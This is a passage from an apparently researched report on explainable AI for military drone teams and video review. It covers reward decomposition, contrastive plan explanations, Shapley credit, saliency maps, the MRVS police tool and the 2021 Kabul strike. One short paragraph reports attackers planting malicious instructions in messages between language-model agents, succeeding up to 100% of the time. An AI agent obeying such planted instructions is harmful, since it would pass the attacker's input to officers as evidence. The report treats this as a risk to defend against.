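Many agents trained by reinforcement learning choose between actions by comparing Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. A single total hides the reasons for a choice. Reward decomposition keeps a separate total for each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_safety(s, a) + Q_pictures(s, a)

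Suppose drone A can reach its next checkpoint through the valley or over the ridge, and its software predicts these values:

| Component | Valley | Ridge | Ridge minus valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −7 | −3 |
| Safety | −9 | −2 | +7 |
| Pictures | +12 | +12 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | +3 | +4 |

The drone takes the ridge because, compared with the valley, it loses 3 points for the longer route but gains 7 for the lower risk of enemy fire. An operator who sees only the totals, −1 for the valley and 3 for the ridge, learns that the ridge is better. The components also show that the drone would have taken the valley if the difference in safety had been less than 3 points.

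The totals add up because the reward at each step is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This works only if the software calculates every component for the same future behaviour. During training, it therefore finds the next action with the highest combined value and uses it to update all three components. If it instead calculated the time component as if the drone would always take the fastest route from then on, the figure would be based on a route the drone might not take.

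The chart is faithful in that the agent acts on the sum of these numbers, but each number is a neural network's prediction. The −9 for the valley may reflect an air-defence site that the drone has detected, or it may be a quirk of the training. The chart is also limited to the reward components that the designers chose. If they never gave a separate reward for staying in radio contact, the chart cannot show that radio contact mattered.

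When a team shares rewards, robot A's 12 points for pictures may include pictures that robot B will take, because the decomposition separates rewards by kind and not by the robot that earns them.

### Asking why another robot did not get the job

Before a team sets out, an operator may have to approve a plan that assigns tasks to robots, puts the tasks in order and sets the routes. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, built a tool for questioning such plans with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. Like Winikoff's method for single agents, it gives contrastive explanations, but it does so by working out what the alternative would involve:

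1. The user asks why a certain robot is not assigned to a certain task, which specifies a different allocation.
2. The planner calculates a schedule and routes for that allocation.
3. The tool checks whether the new plan is possible. It is not if a robot lacks a required ability, a task comes before one it depends on, or no route exists.
4. If the plan is possible, the tool compares it with the original. It keeps every change in who does what, but only those differences in timing that exceed 10%.
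5. It inserts the results into sentence templates, together with the relevant abilities and speeds.

The tool doesn't assume that the original plan is right. The planner may have found the best plan for the data it received, while a person entered the data wrongly. In one example, the planner had sent an ambulance to clear debris, and the user asked about the dump truck. The answer was that the truck would lengthen the mission from about 46 minutes to 63, and it listed speeds of 40 metres per second for the ambulance and 4 for the truck. The ambulance's correct speed was 8. A user who noticed the 40 could fix it. (The answer also called the delay 32%, although its own figures make it 39%.)

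Schneider and colleagues tested the tool with 22 people at a US university. Half used it and half used an earlier tool, CMAoE, which shows differences in timing in a table and, if an alternative is impossible, reports only that it cannot run. Everyone worked through the same six simulated emergencies, each with four vehicles and seven tasks, such as rescuing people, clearing debris and defusing a bomb. Two of the emergencies had correct data, and the other four had five errors each. Participants first judged whether the plan was correct. If they suspected a mistake, they could ask for explanations and change the data.

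| Measure | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Initial plan judged correctly, before any explanation | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Errors fixed | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary corrections, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Faulty scenarios that still had an error at the end | 75% | 100% |
| Final plan judged correctly | 18.2% | 22.7% |

CE-MRS users fixed about twice as many errors as the other group. They did better on errors in the vehicles' abilities and the tasks' requirements, while the two groups did about equally well on wrong speeds. Both groups received explanations, so the study doesn't measure how much an explainer helps compared with having none. The study was also small, and the paper's description of the participants contains a mistake, since the reported genders add up to 27 people.

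The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who has to approve a mission. If 75% of the faulty scenarios still had an error and CE-MRS users judged only 18.2% of the final plans correctly, they must have approved a faulty plan more than half the time. Schneider and colleagues do not find this entirely surprising, because neither tool was designed to assess whether a plan is the best one. But a user who has just found and fixed three errors may well think the plan is now sound.

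### Dividing credit by the Shapley value

After a mission, a commander may want to know how much each drone contributed. Suppose drones A and B carry cameras and drone C carries only a radio relay. Alone, A would find 8 vehicles, B would find 4 and C would find none. With C in the air, the other drones can also search behind a ridge, which doubles the number of vehicles they find. A and B together would find 12 vehicles, A and C 16, B and C 8, and all three 24.

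Counting reports credits drone A with 16 vehicles, B with 8 and C with none, although the team would have missed half the vehicles without C. Counting the vehicles the team would have missed without each drone credits A with 16, B with 8 and C with 12, which adds up to 36 although the mission found only 24.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids both problems. It imagines that the drones join the team one at a time, credits each with the increase when it joins, and averages over every possible order:

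| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The shares add up to 24, and the relay gets as much credit as the second camera. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) lists work by Heuillet and colleagues that applies the same idea to cooperating agents.

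The calculation needs a score for every combination of drones, including combinations that never flew. These scores have to come from a simulator, so the shares are only as accurate as the simulation. An engineer can model "without C" by removing C, leaving it hovering or having it move at random, and each choice may produce different shares. The shares also do not explain why any drone acted as it did, or determine which people should answer for a bad result.

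The same arithmetic can divide credit among a robot's inputs. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) studies how swarm patterns arise from robots that each follow a simple reward. It uses a method called SHAP to estimate how much each thing a robot observes contributes to its movement. The researchers then hide one of these inputs and retrain the robots. If the swarm pattern collapses, the input was necessary and not just correlated with the pattern. They also introduce a virtual robot that the others cannot see and examine how the policy would respond in different positions. This approach comes closer than the other techniques to explaining an outcome that no robot chose, but it is suited to developers, because an operator cannot retrain a swarm during a mission.

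### Air combat and wargame simulations

Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, review explanation methods for teams of learning agents and adapt several to simulated air battles to see what these methods reveal about the agents' behaviour. They conclude that the lack of explanations holds back the use of such agents in sensitive military settings. They propose uses in strategic planning and in training military personnel, where people have more time to study an explanation than a pilot has in combat.

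The work is part of a long collaboration between the Swiss defence ministry and an AI institute at SUPSI, a university of applied sciences in southern Switzerland, and it won a best paper award at a NATO symposium. Some of the group's agents have a structure that makes them easier to explain. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a commander policy chooses which low-level policy each aircraft uses. An analyst can follow the joint plan by looking at which policy the commander assigned to each aircraft and when. It is harder to explain why the commander made those assignments, because the commander is also a learned policy.

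All of this work is still in simulation. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj and Schneider (2025) connected trained agents to VR-Forces, a widely used military simulator, so that people can fly against them.

Kitware's *MIXTAPE* puts several explanation methods into one piece of software. The company developed it with Penn State University and US Army funding, and has released the core components as open source. The agents play scenarios in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, on maps that can reproduce real terrain from elevation data. A user can replay two runs side by side and examine them in several ways:

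- Reward charts show how an agent balances goals over time, for instance when it stops fighting to head for an objective.
- State machines represent a learned policy as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Kitware found these particularly useful for understanding failures.
- Clustering compares activity inside the agents' neural networks to find out when team members coordinate.

The clustering results need careful reading. Two networks may show similar activity because the agents are coordinating, or because both have just detected the same enemy.

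These tools are meant to support after-action review, a structured discussion in which a unit compares what it planned with what happened and works out why. Replays help show what happened, and the reward charts partly explain why. The plan is harder to recover because agents trained by reinforcement learning do not record one. Reviewers would have to compare the replay with the commander's orders or a state machine that describes what the agents should have done.

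Kitware is also exploring whether a language model could write the reviews. In early experiments, one such model, LLaMA-VID, described the agents' behaviour from game footage. A model given only the footage can describe a retreat, but any reason it gave for the retreat would be a guess, because the footage doesn't show the agents' calculations. Kitware includes user studies in its development process but reports no results from them.

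Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, extracted strategies from sequences of actions by several agents and asked users about the resulting explanations. Participants found the explanations comprehensible at various levels of detail. The study measured how explainable the strategies seemed. It is easier to make strategies seem explainable than to give users an accurate understanding of the agents.

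### Three frameworks for defence and disaster response

Some researchers have proposed complete frameworks in which several agents work together and give reasons. Three designs from 2026 have military or emergency uses. All three exist only as descriptions, and their papers contain no test results.

Dikshit, Tchappi and Najjar (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving UAV Agents*, combine BDI drones with federated learning. The setting for this Luxembourg design is disaster response. Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stay on separate machines. One round has four steps:

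1. A server sends the current model to every drone.
2. Each drone trains its copy on the images it has collected.
3. Each drone sends its new weights to the server but keeps its images.
4. The server averages the weights, and the next round starts with the result.

The average usually gives more influence to drones with more data. Suppose drones trained on 600, 300 and 100 images return values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the same weight. The new value is (600 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.9) / 1,000, or 0.45.

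In the Luxembourg design, each drone then translates the model's outputs into beliefs. For example, a confident detection of a collapsed structure becomes "Zone A is critically damaged". If several drones report serious damage in neighbouring zones, they may adopt a joint goal of assessing them. The drones explain their behaviour in terms of these beliefs and goals, with different versions for rescuers and disaster managers. A joint goal could explain a drone's behaviour by referring to the rest of the team, which the trace of the hovering drone did not do.

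However, federated learning makes the beliefs themselves harder to investigate, because it is designed to avoid gathering all the training images in one place. If the shared model misclassifies an intact roof as collapsed, the cause may lie in images that another agency's drone collected.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on large language models for Brazil's navy, army and air force. Its agents are programs at a headquarters rather than robots. An orchestrator receives a request from an officer, breaks it into subtasks and delegates them to specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. One agent might correlate radar detections with intercepted signals while another compares routes. A human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational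 or weapon systems.

Each recommendation has to come with a justification that the officer can trace to its sources. Braga and colleagues propose to measure this as the share of recommendations that have a complete chain of evidence. But a complete chain shows only which sources the agents consulted. A language model could cite accurate radar and signals reports and still draw a conclusion that follows from neither. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses teams of people and drone swarms, similarly warns that a dashboard may meet a formal requirement for explanations without giving operators any real ability to check or correct the result.

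The messages agents send one another are another weakness. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attackers impersonated agents or planted malicious instructions in their messages, and succeeded up to 100% of the time where safeguards were inadequate. An explanation built from such messages could present the attacker's input as evidence. The proposal therefore calls for authenticated sources and complete logs, though a prototype remains future work.

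*S-AI-DEF* (Slaoui, 2026) proposes a central "MetaAgent" that activates only the specialised agents a mission needs. The 21 specialised agents do jobs such as reconnaissance, logistics and checking the rules of engagement. The system also has an unusual set of "hormones", numbers between 0 and 1 that spread through the network of agents and fade with time. They represent urgency, threat, recovery, legal compliance and coordination. A high threat level gives priority to threat assessment, while a high compliance level reduces the urgency and threat levels.

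In Slaoui's equations, an agent releases a hormone according to an S-shaped curve. With a threshold of 0.5 and a steepness of 10, a threat reading of 0.7 gives a release rate of 0.88. People could inspect the hormone levels, and the system would log them along with the agents it activated. This would help to explain why the system gave priority to threat assessment. To find where the threat signal came from, however, an investigator would have to trace it back through every agent that had passed it on.

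The abstract mentions simulations that demonstrate these abilities, but the paper reports none. Results would be useful, because the equations appear to contain a mistake. If the term meant to spread a hormone is defined in the usual way, its printed sign would make neighbouring agents' hormone levels diverge instead of evening out.

### Large teams, conflicting beliefs and lost links

Computing exact Shapley values requires simulating every combination of robots, and each additional robot doubles the number of combinations. Three drones form 8 combinations, counting the empty one, but 20 drones form 1,048,576. If simulating one combination takes a minute, a single computer would need about two years for 20 drones and about 2,000 years for 30. Engineers can instead estimate the values by averaging each drone's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which the drones could join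 the team. A thousand orders for 20 drones would take about two weeks.

Reward decomposition takes less computation than contrastive explanation, but it can give the user a lot to read. Twenty drones with three reward components and two possible routes each produce 120 numbers for a single moment. Contrastive explanations require the planner to work out a new plan for every question, and the user has to think of the right question. In a pilot study, Schneider and colleagues found that even four robots and seven tasks demanded considerable effort from users, so they kept to those numbers.

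Drones in a team may also disagree. If drone A reports with a score of 0.7 that a bridge is intact and drone B reports with 0.8 that it is destroyed, Dikshit and colleagues would have the drones negotiate or defer to the source with higher confidence. Deferring would favour B, but a difference of 0.1 means little if the scores are badly calibrated. A vote may not help much either, because drones that use the same federated model tend to make the same mistakes, so three matching reports from them are weaker evidence than three independent ones. Both reports could also be true if an explosion destroyed the bridge after A's visit and before B's. An explanation that gives only the winning belief hides these possibilities, so the team's record should keep the rejected report with its time and score.

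When a link fails, part of the explanation may be missing. If C crashes behind the ridge with its log, the other drones can report when they last heard from it but not what it did next. A drone that misses several rounds of federated learning also has an older model than the others and may label the same building differently. To explain the difference, an investigator would need to know which version each drone was using. Dikshit and colleagues suggest replacing the central server with decentralised or hierarchical averaging where connections are unreliable, but this would create more model versions to track.

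In S-AI-DEF, agents can take over from missing peers and elect temporary leaders when links are lost. But when an agent's communications are jammed, the equations as printed lower all of its hormone levels, including the one for legal compliance that is supposed to hold urgency back. A separate agent can still veto actions that break the rules of engagement, but a jammed drone may not be able to reach it.

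## Reviewing drone video with explainable AI

Drone crews record far more video than people can watch. Ukraine's OCHI system, which analyses footage from more than 15,000 drone crews, had accumulated over two million hours of it by December 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 228 years of combat footage powers next-generation AI drones* (2024). One person watching eight hours a day would need almost 700 years to see it all. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* gives fewer fatigue-related errors as one reason for having software review footage first. The software flags clips that seem to matter, and explanations are supposed to help the person reviewing them decide whether to believe it.

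### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The best-known American attempt began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven. Its first job was to use machine learning to find and label objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. After thousands of its employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract for the project. By October 2022, the Pentagon was dividing up the project, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022).

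The name Maven now usually refers to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many kinds of data for commanders and speeds up targeting. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations.

The number of Maven Smart System users has since grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The war with Iran drove much of the growth. Another official said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and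 the Coast Guard also wants the system (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

These figures measure scale and speed. The officials did not say how many of the 13,000 targets were first identified in video by software, or how often the software's labels were wrong.

### Ukraine's Avengers system

Ukraine's closest equivalent for video is Avengers, which scans drone footage inside a military data system called DELTA. It handles more than 100,000 video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (August 2026). The figure in the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025) was half that but covered only fixed-wing drones. The training data consist of five million labelled battlefield frames. Britain is to be the first foreign partner with access to the platform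 that holds them, under an agreement announced in the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

The ministry also states that the software detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, which would mean it misses about three in ten. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms. In 2025 it claimed the same rate for vehicles and equipment, in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*.

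The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, an opinion piece by a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American assistance mission for Ukraine, describes how an operator handles a detection. The operator has perhaps thirty live feeds on the screen while Avengers scans the video in the background. When it detects an object, an alert flashes beside the feed. The operator looks at the object and classifies it only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer", perhaps just as "car" or "unknown", then publishes it to a shared map with the image, coordinates, time and the name or handle of whoever reported it.

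None of this explains why Avengers flagged the vehicle. But a commander who doubts the report can open the picture and contact the crew that filmed it, which may be more useful than an account of how the neural network works.

### From a frame to a judgment

Suppose a drone is filming a rural road. A pickup truck stops, and two people get out, dig beside the road for four minutes and drive off. They may have buried a bomb or repaired a water pipe. Software can process the video in four steps before an analyst decides what it means, and a different explanation would be useful at each step.

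| Step | Output in this case | What an explanation could show |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Boxes around a truck and two people in each frame | Which parts of the image produced each label |
| Tracking | One truck and two people, followed from frame to frame | Why the software treated boxes in different frames as the same object |
| Activity recognition | "Digging" | Whether the label came from the movement or from the scenery |
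| Summary | "Two people left a truck and dug beside the road" | The frames that support each part of the sentence |
| Analyst's judgment | "Possible roadside bomb" | Which evidence the analyst relied on and which alternatives they considered |

Tracking receives the least attention, but tracking errors can do a lot of damage. If a truck passes under trees and a similar truck comes out, the software may join the two into one track and attribute everything the second truck does to the first. A useful explanation would mark the gap and show the last image before it beside the first image after it, so the analyst can compare them.

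The analyst's judgment needs an explanation as much as the software's output does. An analyst who sees someone digging in the video may infer that the person is burying a bomb, possibly with support from a report about earlier attacks on the same road. If the analyst records only the conclusion, the next person cannot tell how much of it came from the footage.

### Saliency maps for object detection

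A saliency map is an overlay that shows which parts of an image or video most influenced a model's output. One way to make one is to hide parts of the image and see how the output changes. If hiding a tank's gun barrel lowers the model's score for "tank" from 0.84 to 0.30, and hiding the field behind it lowers the score only to 0.82, the barrel influenced the score far more than the field did.

Object detectors complicate this, because they return several boxes, and hiding part of the picture can shift a box as well as change its label. A method called D-RISE therefore explains one box at a time:

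1. It makes a large number of copies of the image, each with different random patches hidden.
2. It runs the detector on every copy.
3. In each copy, it looks for the box most similar to the original one, taking into account both position and label.
4. It combines the patterns of visible patches, giving more weight to copies in which a similar box survived.

As a simplified example, suppose the best box in one copy has an overlap of 0.9 with the original and a label similarity of 0.8. That copy gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. In another copy, where the barrel is hidden, the overlap is 0.7 and the label similarity is 0.3, so the weight is 0.21. After enough copies, the barrel appears bright on the map because copies that showed it tended to get higher weights.

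D-RISE works without access to the detector's weights, so a soldier could in principle use it on an ally's software. But it is too slow for live video on a drone. With 5,000 copies per frame, one second of video at 30 frames per second would take 150,000 runs of the detector. An engineer could still use it afterwards on a few disputed frames. Faster methods such as Grad-CAM work back from the output through the network's calculations, so they need access to those calculations, and their maps are often coarse.

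A map can also look convincing without being faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, erasing what the networks had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same maps, highlighting the outlines of objects that a person expects to see. Grad-CAM passed the test because its maps changed.

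Saliency maps are most useful for exposing a detector that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. If the map highlights the track marks in the mud and not the tank, the detector may miss tanks on tarmac. The maps are much less useful for interpreting what is in the picture. A bright patch on a container means that the container influenced the label, but doesn't show what is inside it. When a vehicle is only 20 pixels wide, as it may be from high altitude, the map may show little more than the vehicle's location, which the detector's bounding box already marks.

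There is still little evidence on whether such maps help military users. *From transparency to trust* (2026), a plan for doctoral research on explainable object detection in defence, proposes a method for finding out which camera a detection depends on when a detector combines infrared and colour cameras. It also proposes an experiment on whether explanations give people well-founded trust in a detector whose reliability changes or make them rely on it too much. The plan, dated July 2026, contains no results.

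### What was in the frame and how it moved

Activities consist largely of movement, which a saliency map for a single image cannot show. Networks that recognise activities take in a short sequence of frames at once. An ordinary saliency map for such a network might highlight a spade without showing whether the network responded to the spade's shape or its up-and-down movement.

In *Discriminating spatial and temporal relevance in deep Taylor decompositions for explainable activity recognition* (2019), Hiley and colleagues used deep Taylor decomposition to explain how a network recognises activities in video. The method starts with the network's score for a label and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among each layer's inputs according to how much they contributed. Every pixel in every frame ends up with a share of the score, called its relevance.

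To separate movement from appearance, Hiley and colleagues take one frame and repeat it to make a clip in which nothing moves. They run the network and the decomposition on this frozen clip. Any relevance that remains must come from what is in the frame, so they call it spatial. They subtract it from the relevance in the real clip and attribute the rest to motion. With made-up numbers for the people digging, the result might be:

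| Part of the frame | Relevance in real clip | Relevance in frozen clip | Attributed to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spade and arms | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare earth | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Here, the movement of the spade and arms accounts for 4 of the 10 points. If the last column contained only zeros, the analyst would know that the network had called the scene "digging" because of the earth and the spade, and that it might have given the same label to two people standing and holding tools.

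The subtraction is a rough approximation because it assumes that appearance and movement make separate contributions that add up. A network may instead respond to a spade only when the spade moves. A frozen clip is also unlike the videos the network learned from, so the network may respond to it oddly. Hiley and colleagues tried the method on UCF-101, a public collection of short clips of human actions, and demonstrated it with two examples. They did not test whether it helped analysts.

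The Selective Relevance tool grew out of this work. It identifies relevance that changes quickly between frames and highlights it as motion. DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from the same British-American research alliance as Preece and Cerutti's layered explanations, describes a version that runs in real time on a small processor near the sensor. It also works with sound. When a network detected an explosion, the tool highlighted the blast's origin and parts of the debris cloud's leading edge as motion, and other debris as spatial.

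The tool is meant for an operator who is still getting used to a sensor and finds a live overlay more convenient than asking "why?" each time. DAIS reports trying it with four kinds of video network, but gives no figures for accuracy or the tool's effect on operators. It places the work at technology readiness level 3 to 4, roughly between a proof of concept and a component tested in a laboratory. Drone video may be harder than the explosion example, because the camera moves too. Relevance can shift across the frame even when nothing on the ground has moved, unless software first steadies the picture.

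DAIS also argues that the method makes deception harder, since an enemy would have to fake the video, the sound and a plausible explanation at once. This may be true of a crude decoy, but it is less true of a real truck doing something harmless that looks suspicious.

### Models that describe footage and point to frames

Vision-language models give explanations in words. They convert video frames into numbers that a language model can process together with text. An analyst could ask "Did anyone leave the truck?" and get the answer "Yes, two people, at 14:32:10", along with the frame. The time stamp lets the analyst go straight to that moment and check the answer.

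A reviewer who checks the frame can tell whether the answer is right, but not whether the model based its answer on that frame, because the model can guess and still attach a genuine timestamp.

Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, built and tested a tool of this kind for police, with the US Army Research Office among their funders. The tool, MRVS, reviews video from ground robots. It doesn't take free questions about the footage (two of the officers who tried it asked for that) but puts the same request to a model for every short interval:

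1. Detection and tracking software draws boxes around people, vehicles and other objects.
2. The tool cuts the video into overlapping intervals of about 10 seconds.
3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructed to act as a surveillance analyst and given a list of relevant events, examines each interval.
4. The tool produces a card with the type of event, a description, a rationale, a confidence level and a representative frame.

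Two of these items are less informative than their names suggest. The representative frame is the one with the most distinct objects, which may not show the event. In the digging example, it could be a frame in which three cars happened to drive past. The confidence level is just the word "high", "medium" or "low", which the model was told to supply. Zhou and colleagues cite other research that found such statements reasonably well calibrated, but they do not report how often each level was right in their own test.

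The researchers measured how well the tool found events. Students acted out incidents such as robberies, fights and falls on a university campus while a robot filmed them, by day and by night. The researchers cut 20 of these videos into 1,183 segments of 30 seconds, of which 379 contained a relevant event. Precision is the share of the tool's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that it finds.

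| Software | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MRVS | 0.473 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 2.0 without the additions | 0.696 | 0.359 |

HolmesVAD, a specialised model that other researchers had designed to detect and explain unusual events in video, found only about 1% of the events.

Zhou and colleagues made MRVS quick to raise an alert because they considered a missed incident worse than a false alarm. The rates imply that MRVS found roughly 240 of the 379 eventful segments and raised about 275 false alarms, while plain Gemini found about 135 and raised about 60. MRVS therefore raised about two additional false alarms for each additional event it found. Newer models may well do better, but developers would still have to choose where to set the threshold. The test checked only whether an alert fell on an eventful segment, not whether the rationale on the card was true.

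### Nine real alerts among 58

In the campus test, almost a third of the segments contained an event. Most surveillance video contains almost no events, so a larger share of alerts would be false. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clips show someone burying a bomb, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 9 clips and wrongly flag about 50.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
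|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No bomb | about 49 | about 941 | 990 |
| Total | about 58 | about 942 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58 alerts, or about 16%, are real, even though the detector seems accurate. Clips without a bomb outnumber clips with one by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the clips without a bomb produces most of the alerts. With the rates MRVS had on campus, the detector would find six or seven of the ten events but raise about 340 false alarms per 1,000 clips, so only about one alert in 50 would be real.

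Explanations can help the analyst review the 58 alerts. If a saliency map or a representative frame lets the analyst dismiss 40 of the 49 false alarms in a few seconds each, only 18 clips need a careful look, and half of those are real. But the analyst has to remain willing to dismiss alerts, and a fluent rationale such as "two people appear to conceal an object" can make a false alarm more persuasive. The analyst may also wrongly dismiss one of the nine real alerts because its explanation looks weak.

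Explanations cannot help analysts find the tenth bomb, because the detector raised no alert to explain. The clip showing it is among 942 that nobody plans to watch. If analysts check a random 100 of these, they have only about an 11% chance of including it. They could lower the detector's threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms. A second sensor or a report from someone on the ground might find the bomb with less work.

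Ukraine's 70% figure corresponds to the 90% in this example. Without a false-alarm rate and an estimate of how often targets appear in the video, nobody outside the ministry can work out what share of Avengers' alerts are real.

### Police professionals and the MRVS tool

Zhou and colleagues also asked police what they wanted from such a tool and had them try it. The first study involved five professionals with 7 to 22 years of experience, from five agencies in one US state. They helped settle a list of 38 relevant events, from arson to propping doors open, and described how they reviewed video. One detective might have to find 15 seconds of relevant video in three or four hours of footage. Quick detection was not enough for another participant, who also wanted to know why the software flagged something as evidence.

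For the second study, nine professionals with at least five years of experience used MRVS in their own offices. Each session lasted between 75 and 120 minutes and included three tasks:

- find and verify video of a reported fight on a bridge;
- review the alerts from one shift and separate real events from false alarms;
- find a suspect or vehicle from a witness's description.

All nine participants completed the tasks without help and felt the tool reduced their workload compared with watching all the footage. Six welcomed the written explanations even when they were imperfect. Six also said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance, and one of them recognised a mistake just by looking at the image. The image may have mattered more than the written explanation for dismissing false alarms.

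Many of the missed events were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the frame, where a moving robot often catches things. One detective said of missed events, "I know exactly where to start", because the map and timeline narrowed the search. That works only if somebody has reported the event, such as the fight on a bridge in the first task.

Another detective relied more on detections marked "high" and checked those marked "low" carefully. The designers hoped people would use the confidence level this way, and doing so is sensible if the levels are accurate. If they are not, it can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it.

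The participants insisted that people make the final decision. "AI can't testify in court", one said, and four of the nine had legal concerns about relying too heavily on evidence that AI had selected. Some also wanted access controls, regular audits, and software that requires a case number before a search.

The study is useful evidence about what experienced reviewers want, but only weak evidence that explanations improve their work. It had no comparison group without explanations, and the reported benefits are the participants' impressions, not measured gains in speed or accuracy. The incidents were staged, and nobody was trying to fool the software. A military reviewer would face camouflage and decoys, and would usually see people from above and from much further away.

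### Live triage and training after a mission

During a mission, a reviewer may have only seconds, so an explanation for live triage has to be readable at a glance. It can include the image, the bounding box, a score and perhaps one line of text. Ukraine's process fits this well, since the operator judges the picture and can leave the label at "unknown". The vehicle could drive off while the reviewer is reading a long rationale, and a saliency map that requires thousands of runs of the detector would arrive too late.

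After a mission, the crew has time to review each alert, using the slower methods if necessary. An instructor could hide the software's labels, ask trainees what they see and compare their answers with the detector's output and saliency map. Kitware's MIXTAPE offers similar replays for simulated battles. The session can also improve the software if someone corrects the labels and adds the clips to its training data. Someone also has to watch a sample of the unflagged footage, because reviewing alerts reveals false alarms but not misses.

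Explainable AI is much harder to use in investigations of civilian harm. Investigators need to know what the video showed, what the software identified in it, and what the people involved saw and believed at the time. They need the original footage, every alert with its time, the version of the model that raised it, and a record of who accepted or dismissed it. An explanation generated months later by a newer model is evidence about that model, not the one used at the time. Investigators also need evidence beyond the video, including logs, wreckage and witness accounts.

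### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had intelligence that another attack would involve a white Corolla.

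Analysts followed the car by drone for about eight hours. They saw its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, make several stops, including one at a place they connected with Islamic State, and load the car with what they took to be explosives. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. New York Times reporters later obtained security camera footage from its office that showed him filling containers with water to take home. In September, the Pentagon admitted the strike had been a mistake.

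Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed errors in carrying it out, combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. The people watching had been told to expect an attacker in a white Corolla, and ordinary errands fitted that expectation.

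Explainable software would have done little to prevent this. A detector could have labelled the car, the driver and the containers correctly, and a saliency map could have confirmed that the label "container" came from the containers. Activity recognition could have returned "loading" and highlighted the movement of the men's arms. A vision-language model could have written that a man loaded containers into a white Corolla, and cited the exact frames. All of these outputs would have been accurate, and all would have fitted the belief that the car held a bomb. The analysts wrongly inferred that the containers held explosives, and the drone's video could not show what was inside them.

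Said found that the footage did show a child in the strike area about two minutes before the launch, though he said this was easy to miss in real time. A detector that flagged "possible child" and displayed the frame might have given the crew a reason to stop, if the alert had reached the right person within those two minutes. But the child was the kind of small, brief detail that MRVS often missed on campus. If the detector had also missed the child, its explanations of the car and the containers would not have shown that a child was there.

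A searchable index of everyone who appeared in the video could have helped the investigation find the child sooner. A record of alerts could have shown whether software had missed the child or a person had dismissed the warning. Neither would have shown what was in the containers. Establishing that took a camera on the ground and people who knew Ahmadi. Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. Software could help them by listing harmless interpretations of the same footage, much as Preece and Cerutti's marketplace system compared "dance" and "riot" as interpretations. That list could have included water, but someone would still have had to take the possibility seriously before the launch.

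## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An explanation can give an operator a better understanding of a machine without leading to better decisions. Researchers who test explanations on people measure four outcomes, which do not always improve together:

- Understanding is knowing what the machine is doing and why, and being able to predict what it will do next. Experimenters often test it by pausing a simulation and asking questions.
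- Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the machine. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire.
- Appropriate reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
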